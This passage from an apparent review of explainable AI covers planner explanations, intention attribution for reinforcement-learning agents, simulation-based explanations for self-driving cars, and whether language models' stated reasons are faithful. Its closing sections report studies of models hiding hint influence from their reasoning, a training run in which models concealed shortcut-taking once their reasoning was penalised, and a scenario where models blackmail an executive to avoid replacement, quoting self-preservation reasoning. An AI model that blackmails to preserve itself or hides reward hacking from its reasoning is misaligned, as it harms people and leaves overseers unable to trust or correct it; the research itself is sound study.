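Each of these is a *minimal unsolvable subset*, a set of wishes that the agent can't meet together but could if any one were removed. A *minimal correction set* is a set of wishes that the person could drop to make the rest achievable, where dropping only some of them wouldn't be enough. Here she has two options, giving up good coffee or giving up both free coffee and the five-minute limit. A correction has to remove at least one wish from every conflict, so a program can work out the corrections from a complete list of conflicts.

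Conflicts and corrections answer different questions. Suppose the agent brings coffee from the kitchen and a user asks why it isn't good coffee. The agent can answer that good coffee conflicts with two requirements, that the coffee be free and that it arrive within five minutes. If she asks how she could get good coffee, the correction is to give up both requirements. If she had heard about only the first conflict, she might agree to pay and still expect the coffee within five minutes.

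People often change their wishes one at a time. When a change makes the problem unsolvable, *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* suggests reporting only the conflicts that involve a wish the person has just added, so that she can judge her latest decision.

This doesn't help someone who has only one wish. Another method looks for something that every successful plan must achieve on the way. If the agent can't get kitchen coffee because it can't get a card, "it can't get a card" is a much more useful explanation than "there is no plan". But an unsolvable problem has no successful plans to examine. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) therefore simplifies the problem until it has a solution, finds the steps that every solution to the simpler problem must include, and checks which of them the agent can't achieve in the more detailed version. Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable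 Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, use a similar idea for systems in which some quantities, such as speed or water level, change continuously. If every route to the goal goes through a doorway that the robot can't reach, the program reports that doorway.

All these explanations assume that no plan exists, but a planner's failure to find one doesn't prove that. None of the 86 problems that Krarup and colleagues' planner failed to solve was found to be provably unsolvable, so in those cases the planner should report only that it found no plan in the time it had. For systems with continuous quantities, no general method can always determine whether a plan exists. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, therefore proposes a separate check of what the system could reach within a fixed bound, which can show that no plan exists within that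 bound.

### Asking in plain language

The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of wishes, and few people can state their wishes in the logical notation that a planner needs. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use language models to address both problems. One model identifies the type of question the person is asking and the wishes it concerns. A conventional program computes the conflicts and corrections, and another model puts them into plain words, summarising if there are many. A further model suggests questions, because people in a pilot study often didn't know what to ask.

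The language models play no part in working out which wishes conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues chose this design because they don't think language models can plan reliably. Even if the models could, the design would have an advantage, because the answer comes from a calculation that someone can check.

In a test of the system, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. There were 19 possible activities and other goals, each worth points, with 224 conflicts between them. About half the participants used the version with language models, where they could type questions or choose suggested ones. The others chose from a fixed list of questions and received standard sentences in reply. The two groups had similar average scores, 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27, but the group with the language models found the explanations more helpful.

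In that group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, but the other group showed no such relationship. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the conversations helped those who used them most. But people who try harder might both ask more questions and score higher, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

The researchers checked 100 of the questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. They didn't measure whether the plain-language answers accurately reported the conflicts the program had found. This is a serious gap, because a summary that leaves out one of two conflicts could lead someone to go to the shop with enough money but not enough time.

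### Correcting the asker's picture of the world

Replanning is a slow way to help a visitor who has never seen a coffee machine with a card reader. If she asks why the agent picked up its card, the planner makes a new plan without that action, in which the agent borrows a colleague's card. If she asks about that card too, the agent goes to the shop in the next plan. She can then guess that the agent needs a card to get coffee from the kitchen, but she would have learned more from one sentence about the machine.

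Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, designed a method to find that sentence. They assume that the planner has one model of the world and the asker has another. A plan that is the best possible in the planner's model may look wasteful in the asker's, or may not seem to work at all. An explanation is a set of corrections to the asker's model that makes the plan look better. It is *complete* if the plan then looks at least as good as any other, or in symbols, if

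C(π, M) = C*(M).

Here M is the asker's model after the corrections, C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π in that model, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in it. In the visitor's original model, the agent could have saved a step by leaving the card on the desk. Once she learns that the machine needs a card, she can see that the agent couldn't have skipped that step.

Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may fall over. Tucking in its arm also makes it crouch. To take a block somewhere, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. A human operator thinks that the robot could move without tucking in its arm or crouching, and that tucking in the arm doesn't make it crouch.

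The shortest complete explanation consists of one correction, that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in. But suppose the operator later learns that the robot also can't move unless it is crouching. She still doesn't know that tucking in the arm makes it crouch, so she now thinks the plan is missing a step. The explanation no longer justifies the plan to her, even though what she learned is true.

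A *monotonic* explanation is one that no further true corrections can undo. The shortest one here has two corrections: the robot has to crouch before it moves, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch. Whatever else the operator learns about the robot, the plan will still look as good as any other.

Yet this explanation doesn't mention that the robot has to tuck in its arm before moving. As far as the operator knows, the robot could simply have crouched. That plan would have been just as short, so it doesn't count against the explanation, but she may well ask why the robot tucked in its arm instead. The one-sentence explanation would have told her. An asker can think a plan is as good as any other and still wonder why the robot chose it.

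The program finds the shortest complete explanation by starting with the asker's model and trying larger and larger sets of corrections until the plan looks best. It finds a monotonic explanation by starting with the planner's model and looking for the largest set of errors the asker could keep without another plan ever looking better. The explanation corrects the remaining errors.

In one test, Chakraborti and colleagues randomly deleted ten items from a model of a toy blocks world and treated the result as the asker's model. The shortest explanations had two or three corrections, and the monotonic ones had three to five, so most of the differences didn't matter to the plan. But the search can be very slow, because the program has to keep checking whether the plan is the best one. For one problem, finding the shortest explanation took 18 seconds with three differences between the models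 and almost two hours with ten.

Later work keeps the distinction between these two kinds of explanation. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses the relationship between conflicts and corrections to search for short explanations, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same definitions of "complete" and "monotonic". Sarwar applies model reconciliation to problems that have no solution, where the program has to correct whatever makes the person think one exists.

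### What does the asker believe?

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program already has the asker's model, but acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn it. If the program gets the model wrong, it may explain the card reader to someone who knows all about the machine but thinks that Ann is in her office. One response, which Krarup and colleagues attribute to Sreedharan, is to find an explanation that works for every model the asker might plausibly have, although some people will then hear things they already know. Brandão and colleagues doubt that model reconciliation will be easy to use for robot movements, because it is hard to tell which obstacles or physical limits a person hasn't noticed.

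Replanning doesn't require the program to guess what the user believes, because she decides what to ask next. She and the planner still need to use the same names for actions and objects.

Model reconciliation also assumes that the asker can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. This is doubtful in the warehouse example, where someone could know every rule about shelves and pallets and still expect Tom to carry pallet 2, because it is hard to foresee that Jerry will get stuck behind Tom. Her model needs no correction, but she does need to see the other plan. By contrast, the visitor who doesn't know about the card reader can easily work out what the agent should do, but she has a false picture of the machine.

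Even a correct model and a perfect reasoner might not be enough to explain the planner's choice. If a planner stops at the first plan it finds, and that plan happens to be the best, showing that it is the best justifies the plan but doesn't explain why the planner chose it.

A false correction can also make a plan look good. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's model, and they point out that a planner could otherwise deceive people. For example, the agent could tell the visitor that it needs the card to open the kitchen door. Its plan would look as sensible to her as if it had told the truth, and she would find out only when she tried to make herself a coffee.

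## Agents whose goals are nowhere written down

A planner can truthfully tell a visitor what the card is for, because its description of the world includes the fact that the coffee machine needs one. An agent that learned by trial and error may have no such description and no stored goal of having coffee, but people will still ask what it was trying to do. Researchers have looked for the answer in extra records kept during training, causal models fitted to the agent's experience, observations of its behaviour, and simulations of what else could have happened.

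### What an action value leaves out

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in total. Many such programs store an *action value* for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow. Later rewards usually count for less. Suppose we train a coffee agent by giving it 10 points for getting coffee, and each step of delay cuts a reward by a tenth. Picking up the card comes two steps before the coffee, so its value is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The trained agent stores 8.1 for "pick up the card", with nothing to show that this value comes from getting coffee.

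Suppose the agent also gets 10 points for handing in its card at reception. This takes just as many steps as the kitchen task, and the morning ends once the agent has done either one. Picking up the card is worth 8.1 whether the agent then goes to the kitchen or to reception, so we can't tell from that value what the card is for.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) uses this kind of ambiguity to prove that no general method can recover an agent's intended outcome from ordinary action values after training. In a review published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that the proof gives only one counterexample. It shows that we can't *always* recover the outcome, but we may still be able to in some cases. The objection is correct, though the reviewer granted that this would still cast doubt on such explanations, since someone looking only at the values may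 not know whether the outcome can be recovered in their case.

The paper's remedy is for the program to store a *belief map* with each action value during training. The map records the situations and actions that the program predicts will follow, again giving later ones less weight. If the agent goes to the kitchen, the map for picking up the card contains 1 for that action, 0.9 for walking to the kitchen and 0.81 for using the machine. If it goes to reception, the map contains 0.9 for walking there and 0.81 for handing in the card. The maps differ even though the action value is 8.1 in both cases.

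In the simplest version, the program updates both records after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

H(s, a) ← (1 − α) H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′)]

Q is the action value and H is the map. The agent took action a in situation s, received reward r and arrived in s′, where a′ is the action with the highest value. The number γ is the discount for delay, here 0.9, and α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The term 1(s, a) is a map with 1 for the current situation and action and 0 everywhere else.

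Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *Supplementary Materials for ‘What Did You Think Would Happen?’* that the two records stay consistent. Multiplying each entry in a map by its reward and adding up the results gives the action value. This is true at the start, when everything is zero. Each update mixes old and new estimates in the same proportions for both records, so if they agreed before the update, they agree after it. In the kitchen case, only using the machine has a reward, so the action value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

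To explain why the agent chose one action rather than another, Yau and colleagues subtract one action's map from the other's. In a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, driving south and driving west had nearly equal values, 14.9908 and 14.9858, but the maps showed two different routes. In blackjack, with 17 points against a dealer's 9, the subtraction showed that drawing another card was more likely to lose the hand.

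The maps take up a lot of memory. The taxi game has 500 situations and six actions, so a table of values needs 3,000 numbers, but a full set of maps needs another 3,000 for each number in that table, or nine million. For larger problems, programs use neural networks instead of tables. Yau and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the maps, but their proof doesn't cover such networks, and the resulting maps were noticeably fuzzier.

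### Expected outcomes and intended ones

The same reviewer asked why one couldn't just run the trained policy and see where it goes. But the agent's expectations may be wrong. If someone removed the coffee machine last night, running the policy will show the agent standing at an empty counter, while its map still shows it using the machine. The authors replied with an example they had constructed, and the reviewer agreed that such a mismatch could matter but wanted evidence from realistic cases. Another reviewer asked how anyone could check that a map shows what an agent intends, and suggested trying the method on an agent whose intentions were already known.

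The second question is harder because a map of what the agent expects includes side effects. The coffee agent's map would include the noise that disturbs the person next door. Keeping only the entries that earn a reward would remove the noise, but then the goal in the explanation would come from the reward. For the CoinRun program, this method would have identified the coin as the goal, although the program turned out to be heading for the end of the level.

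### Tracing actions to rewards

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) use a structural causal model with an action attached to each arrow. Their main example agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The model has four actions and nine variables, such as the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and soldiers. A person draws the arrows, and the program learns the equations during training from records of what each action changed.

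To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action until it reaches variables with no outgoing arrows. The method treats these variables, here the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed, as the agent's goals. If the chain is long, the answer includes only its beginning and end.

To answer "why not build barracks?", the program uses its equations to work out a situation in which barracks would have been the best choice, then compares it with the actual one. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot but would have three in the situation where barracks were best. The program's answer is that building a depot was more desirable because the agent needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

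Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five short clips of the game, and those in the groups with explanations could ask "why?" or "why not?" about the agent's actions. They then watched eight more clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

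| What participants saw | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanations | 10.90 |
| Causal explanations with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Which variable the action was likely to increase | 8.97 |
| The game only | 8.53 |

People given the causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the simpler explanations (p = 0.034), but people given the more detailed version did not. The people who saw only the game had learned very little, since always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8. Asking more questions wasn't associated with a higher score, and the explanations didn't significantly increase trust in the agent.

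So the explanations helped people predict the agent, but they may have done this by teaching people how the game works. Madumal and colleagues say they explain behaviour using knowledge of how actions influence the environment. Their hand-drawn graph does not depend on what the policy learned to pursue. For the CoinRun program, a graph that ended in "coins collected" would lead to the explanation that the agent runs right to get the coin, even after someone moved the coin.

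They did check whether the equations could predict the agent's next action, assuming it plays well. The best version was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only about 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot. A result that poor may mean the graph doesn't fit the agent. But a program that runs to the right for the wrong reason would pass this test as long as the coin stays at the end.

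Later work has extended these models, but they still need a graph. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds "opportunity chains", which concern what an action makes possible later, and uses decision trees to represent the agent's actual policy. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) follows causes across many time steps and uses them to explain why two characters in a coin-collecting game behave differently. In that paper, the graph can come from data instead of an expert, but the program must have it before it can explain anything.

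### Watching from outside

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues developed their policy graphs for observers who have no access to an agent's training, values or rewards. The observer supposes that the agent wants something, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and uses the method to test this in four steps.

The observer chooses a short list of facts for describing any situation, and a program converts recordings of the agent into these descriptions. The program then counts how often the agent took each action in each situation, and which situation followed. The result is a graph whose points are situations and whose arrows are labelled with actions and probabilities.

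The observer proposes a desire the agent may have, specifying an action and the situations in which the agent would want to take it. For the coffee agent, this could be using the kitchen machine while holding a card in front of a working machine.

**Compute the intention.** For each situation, the program calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

I<sub>d</sub>(s) is the sum, over all paths from s to a situation where the agent could fulfil d, of the probability of the path multiplied by the probability that the agent then takes the desired action.

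There may be infinitely many paths, because an agent can walk in circles. So the program works backwards from the situations where the agent could fulfil the desire and stops when the remaining probabilities become tiny. It ignores paths on which the agent has already fulfilled the desire, since otherwise it would count how many times the agent gets coffee instead of calculating the probability that it gets any.

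**Credit the action.** An action counts as being for the sake of the desire if it is expected to raise this probability:

Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I<sub>d</sub>(s′) − I<sub>d</sub>(s) > 0.

We average the intention over the situations s′ that the action may lead to, then subtract the intention in the current situation. The program can also credit an action that has only some chance of raising the intention.

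Suppose an observer has watched the coffee agent on many mornings. Nine times in ten it picked up its card and walked to the kitchen, and otherwise it went to the shop. The kitchen machine was out of order half the time, which the agent discovered only when it got there. At its desk, the agent's intention to use the machine is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Picking up the card raises the intention to 0.5, so the agent picks up the card to get kitchen coffee. Setting off for the shop lowers the intention to 0, so the agent doesn't do that to get kitchen coffee.

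### Soup for two cooks

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried their method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents make onion soup. An agent has to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it to a serving counter. The researchers described each situation by what the two agents were holding, the state of each pot, the direction of each useful object and where the partner was. They built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps, and proposed three desires: putting the first onion in a pot, adding further onions, and serving soup.

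In one situation, an agent is holding a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention to serve soup is 0.505. If we ask why it uses its "interact" action, which scoops up the soup, the answer is that this raises the intention by 0.08. If we ask how it will serve the soup, the program gives the sequence interact, go right, go down, interact again.

In that sequence, the intention jumps to 0.82 after the first step, far more than a rise of 0.08, because the sequence includes only the most favourable next situation at each step. The 0.08 is an average over everything that might happen next.

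An intention of 0.505 is surprisingly low for an agent with a dish in its hand and soup in front of it. The researchers traced this to the agent's partner, a program trained to imitate human players, which was standing near the dishes. The partner often takes a dish itself, and if it can't get soup, it gets stuck holding the dish and stops cooking. So about half the time, the first agent leaves the serving to its partner. Someone who watched only one game might have attributed this to clumsiness.

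The explanation depends on the description including the partner's position. Without it, the program would have averaged this situation with others where the partner was somewhere else, and the reason for the low intention would have been hard to find. But as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out in their longer account of the method, adding more facts makes the probabilities less reliable, because the agent appears fewer times in each description.

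### How much doubt to allow

A 0.1 probability that the coffee agent will return a mug is a poor reason to say that it intends to. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore let the observer set a *commitment threshold*, and the program ignores any intention whose probability is below it. They mostly used 0.5, which the cook's intention to serve soup only just met. With a threshold of 0.51, the program could not have explained why the cook scooped up the soup.

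Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Reliability is measured by the average probability that the agent will fulfil an intention once the program has attributed it. How much of the behaviour the observer can explain is measured by the share of the time that the agent has at least one intention above the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.5, the coffee agent at its desk doesn't count as intending to use the kitchen machine, because its probability of getting coffee there is only 0.45. The program therefore can't explain why the agent picks up its card. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent does count as intending to get kitchen coffee, but on more than half of such mornings it won't get any.

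Calling the second explanation unreliable seems wrong. The machine is out of order on half of all mornings, and the agent went to the kitchen for coffee on those mornings too.

### Wanting and being able

Montese traces this problem to the way the measure multiplies the probability that the agent chooses an action by the probability that the action works. The result mixes how desirable an outcome is to the agent with how feasible it is, so a high intention value may mean that the agent is determined to reach the outcome, that the outcome is easy to reach, or both.

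To fix this, she calculates a second number, the *potential intention*, which is the highest intention the agent could have if it could choose every action until it fulfilled the desire. Our coffee agent has an intention of 0.45 and a potential intention of 0.5, because even an agent that always went to the kitchen would find a working machine only half the time. A second agent, whose machine always works but who goes to the kitchen on only 45% of mornings, also has an intention of 0.45, but its potential intention is 1. The first agent is doing nearly everything it can to get kitchen coffee, while the second usually does something else.

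Montese describes this as work in progress and gives no results yet. She and her colleagues have already applied policy graphs to recordings of real driving, with proposed desires such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. The distinction could matter a lot there, because a low intention to stop might mean that the driver ignores stop signs or that the road was icy.

Potential intention still doesn't distinguish goals from outcomes that are merely likely and easy to bring about. Suppose an observer proposes that the coffee agent wants to disturb its neighbour. Going to the kitchen nearly always disturbs the neighbour, so the agent's intention to do so is high, and walking towards the kitchen raises it. The program would report that the agent walked there to disturb its neighbour.

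Ward and colleagues discuss a case that causes similar trouble. Louis wants to kill his uncle, and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted him dead, and running him over made his death more likely, but Louis didn't do it in order to kill him. Their definition excludes this case because Louis didn't foresee the result. Their behavioural test would rule out the noise too, but to run it we would have to disturb the neighbour ourselves and see whether the agent still went to the kitchen. Someone who only has recordings can't do that, though they may happen to have some from mornings when builders were at work next door.

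Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions in this way may not be right "from a formal perspective". They defend it as useful because people do it all the time, and the program at least checks its attributions against many observations.

### Goals that nobody proposed

A proposed desire can fail the test. In one kitchen, a trained agent often put onions in pots but never served soup, so the graph didn't support the idea that it wanted to serve. However, the observer has to think of each desire to test, because the program can't generate them.

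One kitchen in the Overcooked experiments shows how misleading this can be. A counter separates the two agents, and only the agent on the right can reach the pots and the serving area, so the agent on the left has to pass onions and dishes across. Using the three proposed desires, the researchers found no intentions in the agents on the left and omitted them from the chart for that kitchen. Yet one of these pairs averaged 395 points, which required the agent on the left to keep supplying its partner. An observer who had proposed "put an onion on the counter" as a desire would probably have found that the agent had a strong and steady intention.

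The researchers recommend looking for long stretches without any intention and using them to think of new desires. This is sensible advice, but it works only when a missing desire leaves such a stretch. If an agent returns a mug while fetching coffee, the desire for coffee already explains the whole trip, so there is no stretch that would suggest the second purpose.

Policy graphs also can't be used to assess actions the agent never took under observation. The first cook had only ever interacted, gone up or gone down when in front of the finished soup. If someone asks why it didn't go left, the graph has no record of where that would have led.

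### Rerunning the scene

With a simulator, we can find out what would have followed from an action the agent didn't take. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that does this for self-driving cars. CEMA needs a model that can simulate how a scene could unfold, with realistic variations, but nobody has to draw a causal graph.

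In one scene, a car changes to the left lane after another car cuts in front of it and slows down. A passenger asks why. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the scene could have continued. In some of them the car changes lanes, and in others it doesn't. CEMA then gives two kinds of answer:

- For the purpose, it compares the average results of the two groups on everything the car's planner scores, such as journey time, collisions and acceleration. The largest difference was in journey time, so the answer was that changing lanes would "decrease the time to reach the goal".
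- For the cause in the traffic, it starts the simulations earlier, so that the other cars' behaviour varies too. It then looks for the features of their behaviour that best predict whether the car changes lanes. The answer was that the other car was slower and was decelerating.

The second method follows a psychological theory by Quillien and Lucas. They hold that people imagine alternatives close to what happened and pick out the causes that correlate with the outcome across those alternatives.

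CEMA's answers agreed with experts' explanations in all four scenes that Gyevnar and colleagues tried. In the lane-change scene, it found the main causes even with 20 vehicles, most of which had no influence on the car. The researchers also asked 54 people to explain the scenes, then had 200 others rate CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. CEMA's scored about 3.3 out of 5 and the human ones 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had read the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more, but they had read both CEMA's explanations and human ones.

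The answers about purpose are trustworthy here because the car chooses its route by scoring journey time and the other items. CEMA could also run on a learned policy, but the comparison would then show what the agent gained by its action, not necessarily what it was trying to achieve.

### Letting a language model ask

CEMA's designers had to decide in advance which features of the traffic to compare. Its successor, AXIS, leaves this to a language model. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give the model a description of the scene, the user's question and four commands for a simulator. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, change what one does, or look up what one was doing at a given moment. It drafts an explanation after each result and writes a final one after at most ten rounds.

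To explain the lane change, a model might remove the other vehicle, which had cut in, and find that the car now stays in its lane. It might then put the other vehicle back, keep the car in its lane, and find that the car slows down. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave the wrong cause, that the other vehicle had moved ahead and created space for the lane change.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenes with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, did the evaluation, with no human participants. It compared each explanation with an expert's and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with the simulator.

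| Language model | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time. Explanations from a language model alone mostly didn't help it predict the goal. The simulator improved goal predictions for four of the five models but made next-action predictions worse for three.

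The gains in correctness are probably smaller than they look. For each question, the researchers used the explanation from the round the judge scored highest on correctness and user preference combined. Picking the best of several drafts would raise the scores even if the simulator added nothing, and a model without the simulator had no set of drafts to choose from. Several of the gains are also no larger than the uncertainty in the scores.

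More rounds didn't always help either. In its seventh round, Llama tended to remove a vehicle it hadn't queried before and base its new explanation on that result alone.

AXIS did worst when another driver behaved irrationally or when something was out of sight. In one scene, a car with right of way stops for no apparent reason. The self-driving car infers that another vehicle is hidden behind a building, and stops too. The researchers had told the language models that there might be hidden vehicles, but the models either missed this cause or assumed that every other vehicle was hidden. They also never tried making a driver behave irrationally, apparently because they assumed that everyone follows the rules. They always had a command for making a vehicle do something different, but like the observers who proposed only three desires for the cooks, they tested only the possibilities they had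 come up with.

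## Whether the reason a language model gives is the one it acted on

Language models can explain their own actions as readily as a self-driving car's. Suppose a language model runs the coffee agent. A prompt describes the office and the user's wishes, the model writes "go to the kitchen", and another program carries out the command. When a colleague asks why the agent went there, the model answers that the kitchen's coffee is free. That is a good reason to go to the kitchen, but it may not be the reason the agent acted on.

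### Why a fluent answer is weak evidence

Winikoff's program finds an agent's reasons by searching a tree of its goals, but a language model has no such tree. It writes one word or part of a word at a time, choosing something likely to follow the text so far, and it writes explanations the same way it writes recipes or poems. When the colleague asks his question, that text already includes the prompt and the agent's choice. The model can therefore write a reason a sensible agent would have had, just as it could if the text described somebody else's choice.

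An explanation can be plausible without being *faithful*. To be faithful, it has to name what produced the action, whether or not it sounds plausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to say what users want to hear, and that a model's explanation can change from one run to the next.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. The model reads this text as it continues, so the reasoning can influence the action, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. This makes a chain of thought a better candidate for the explanation of the action. But it may omit something that influenced the model, and it may contain sentences that had no influence.

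### Taking the reason away

The test is the same as for the earlier coffee agents. We change or remove the supposed reason, keep everything else the same, run the agent again and see whether its action changes. A language model usually picks at random among likely continuations, so we have to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent takes the action in each.

Suppose the prompt mentions that kitchen coffee is free, and the user has added, "I'd try the kitchen if I were you." These rates are invented:

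| Prompt | Trips to the kitchen in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Kitchen coffee costs as much as shop coffee | 87 |
| Kitchen coffee is free, but the user's remark is gone | 40 |

The price makes little or no difference, since a drop from 90 to 87 could easily be chance, but the remark makes a large difference. The agent's stated reason, "because it's free", was therefore plausible but unfaithful. Someone who deleted the remark and ran the agent only once would have a 40% chance of seeing it go to the kitchen anyway, and might conclude that the remark didn't matter.

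In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that runs such tests automatically. The system runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts. A second model picks out unexpected behaviour and tries five to fifteen edits to the prompt to find the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain code containing a function with two inputs, "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 runs, for example by saying it ended at 9. With the inputs renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, although the code did the same thing. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the mistake, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. So Gemma had relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

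### Influences that go unmentioned

Researchers often test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful account should mention it. Chen and colleagues did this with six kinds of hint in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

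Young then tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. Individual models mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the effective hints.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Young found earlier that three ways of deciding what counts as a mention gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with Chen and colleagues' 39%. (A DeepSeek model without R1's training in reasoning did so 7% of the time.) Young also ran each model only once per question and hint. He used the most repeatable setting, but some answer switches may still have been unrelated to the hint, and in those cases the model was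 right not to mention it.

A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and omit most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will often not learn about the hint.

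Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, and supports it with different arguments. For example, an agent might answer "yes" when asked whether the kitchen is nearer than the shop, answer "yes" again when asked whether the shop is nearer than the kitchen, and give a sensible-sounding argument each time.

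Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Thought Branches* that a model which leaves a hint out of its reasoning may not have made up that reasoning afterwards. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint had pushed a model towards a wrong answer, and for each one chose a chain of thought that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on, letting it finish 100 times at each step.

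The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. So the reasoning helped produce the answer. The hint affected which facts the model recalled and how readily it reconsidered. With a hint, it wrote "Wait" 30% less often. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning" and point out that a reader may not find a single lie in it.

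Their study of job applications shows how a stated reason can be a real cause of a decision and still leave out something important. A model decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in the name, which suggested a particular gender and ethnicity. Writing that a candidate was overqualified, for example, made the model more likely to turn them down. But the name affected which sentences the model wrote, and those that favoured an interview tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men. On average, differences in what the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the difference in its decisions between these two groups, although the pattern was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. If the model turns down a White man "because he is overqualified", that may be true, but we would also want to know whether it would have written this about a Black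 woman with the same CV.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Google later accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in its reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was going away, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common.

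This was a small training run and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

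### Motives that may not matter

A model can also state a motive that makes no difference to what it does. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that its company is about to replace it, and finds compromising information about the executive responsible. Some models blackmail him, and their reasoning may include sentences that seem to reveal their motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

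To test this, the researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four models. They cut each one off just before a given sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. Often the model wrote much the same thing a little later, so they kept cutting and rerunning until the idea no longer appeared. Sentences about self-preservation took the fewest rounds to remove, about one to four.

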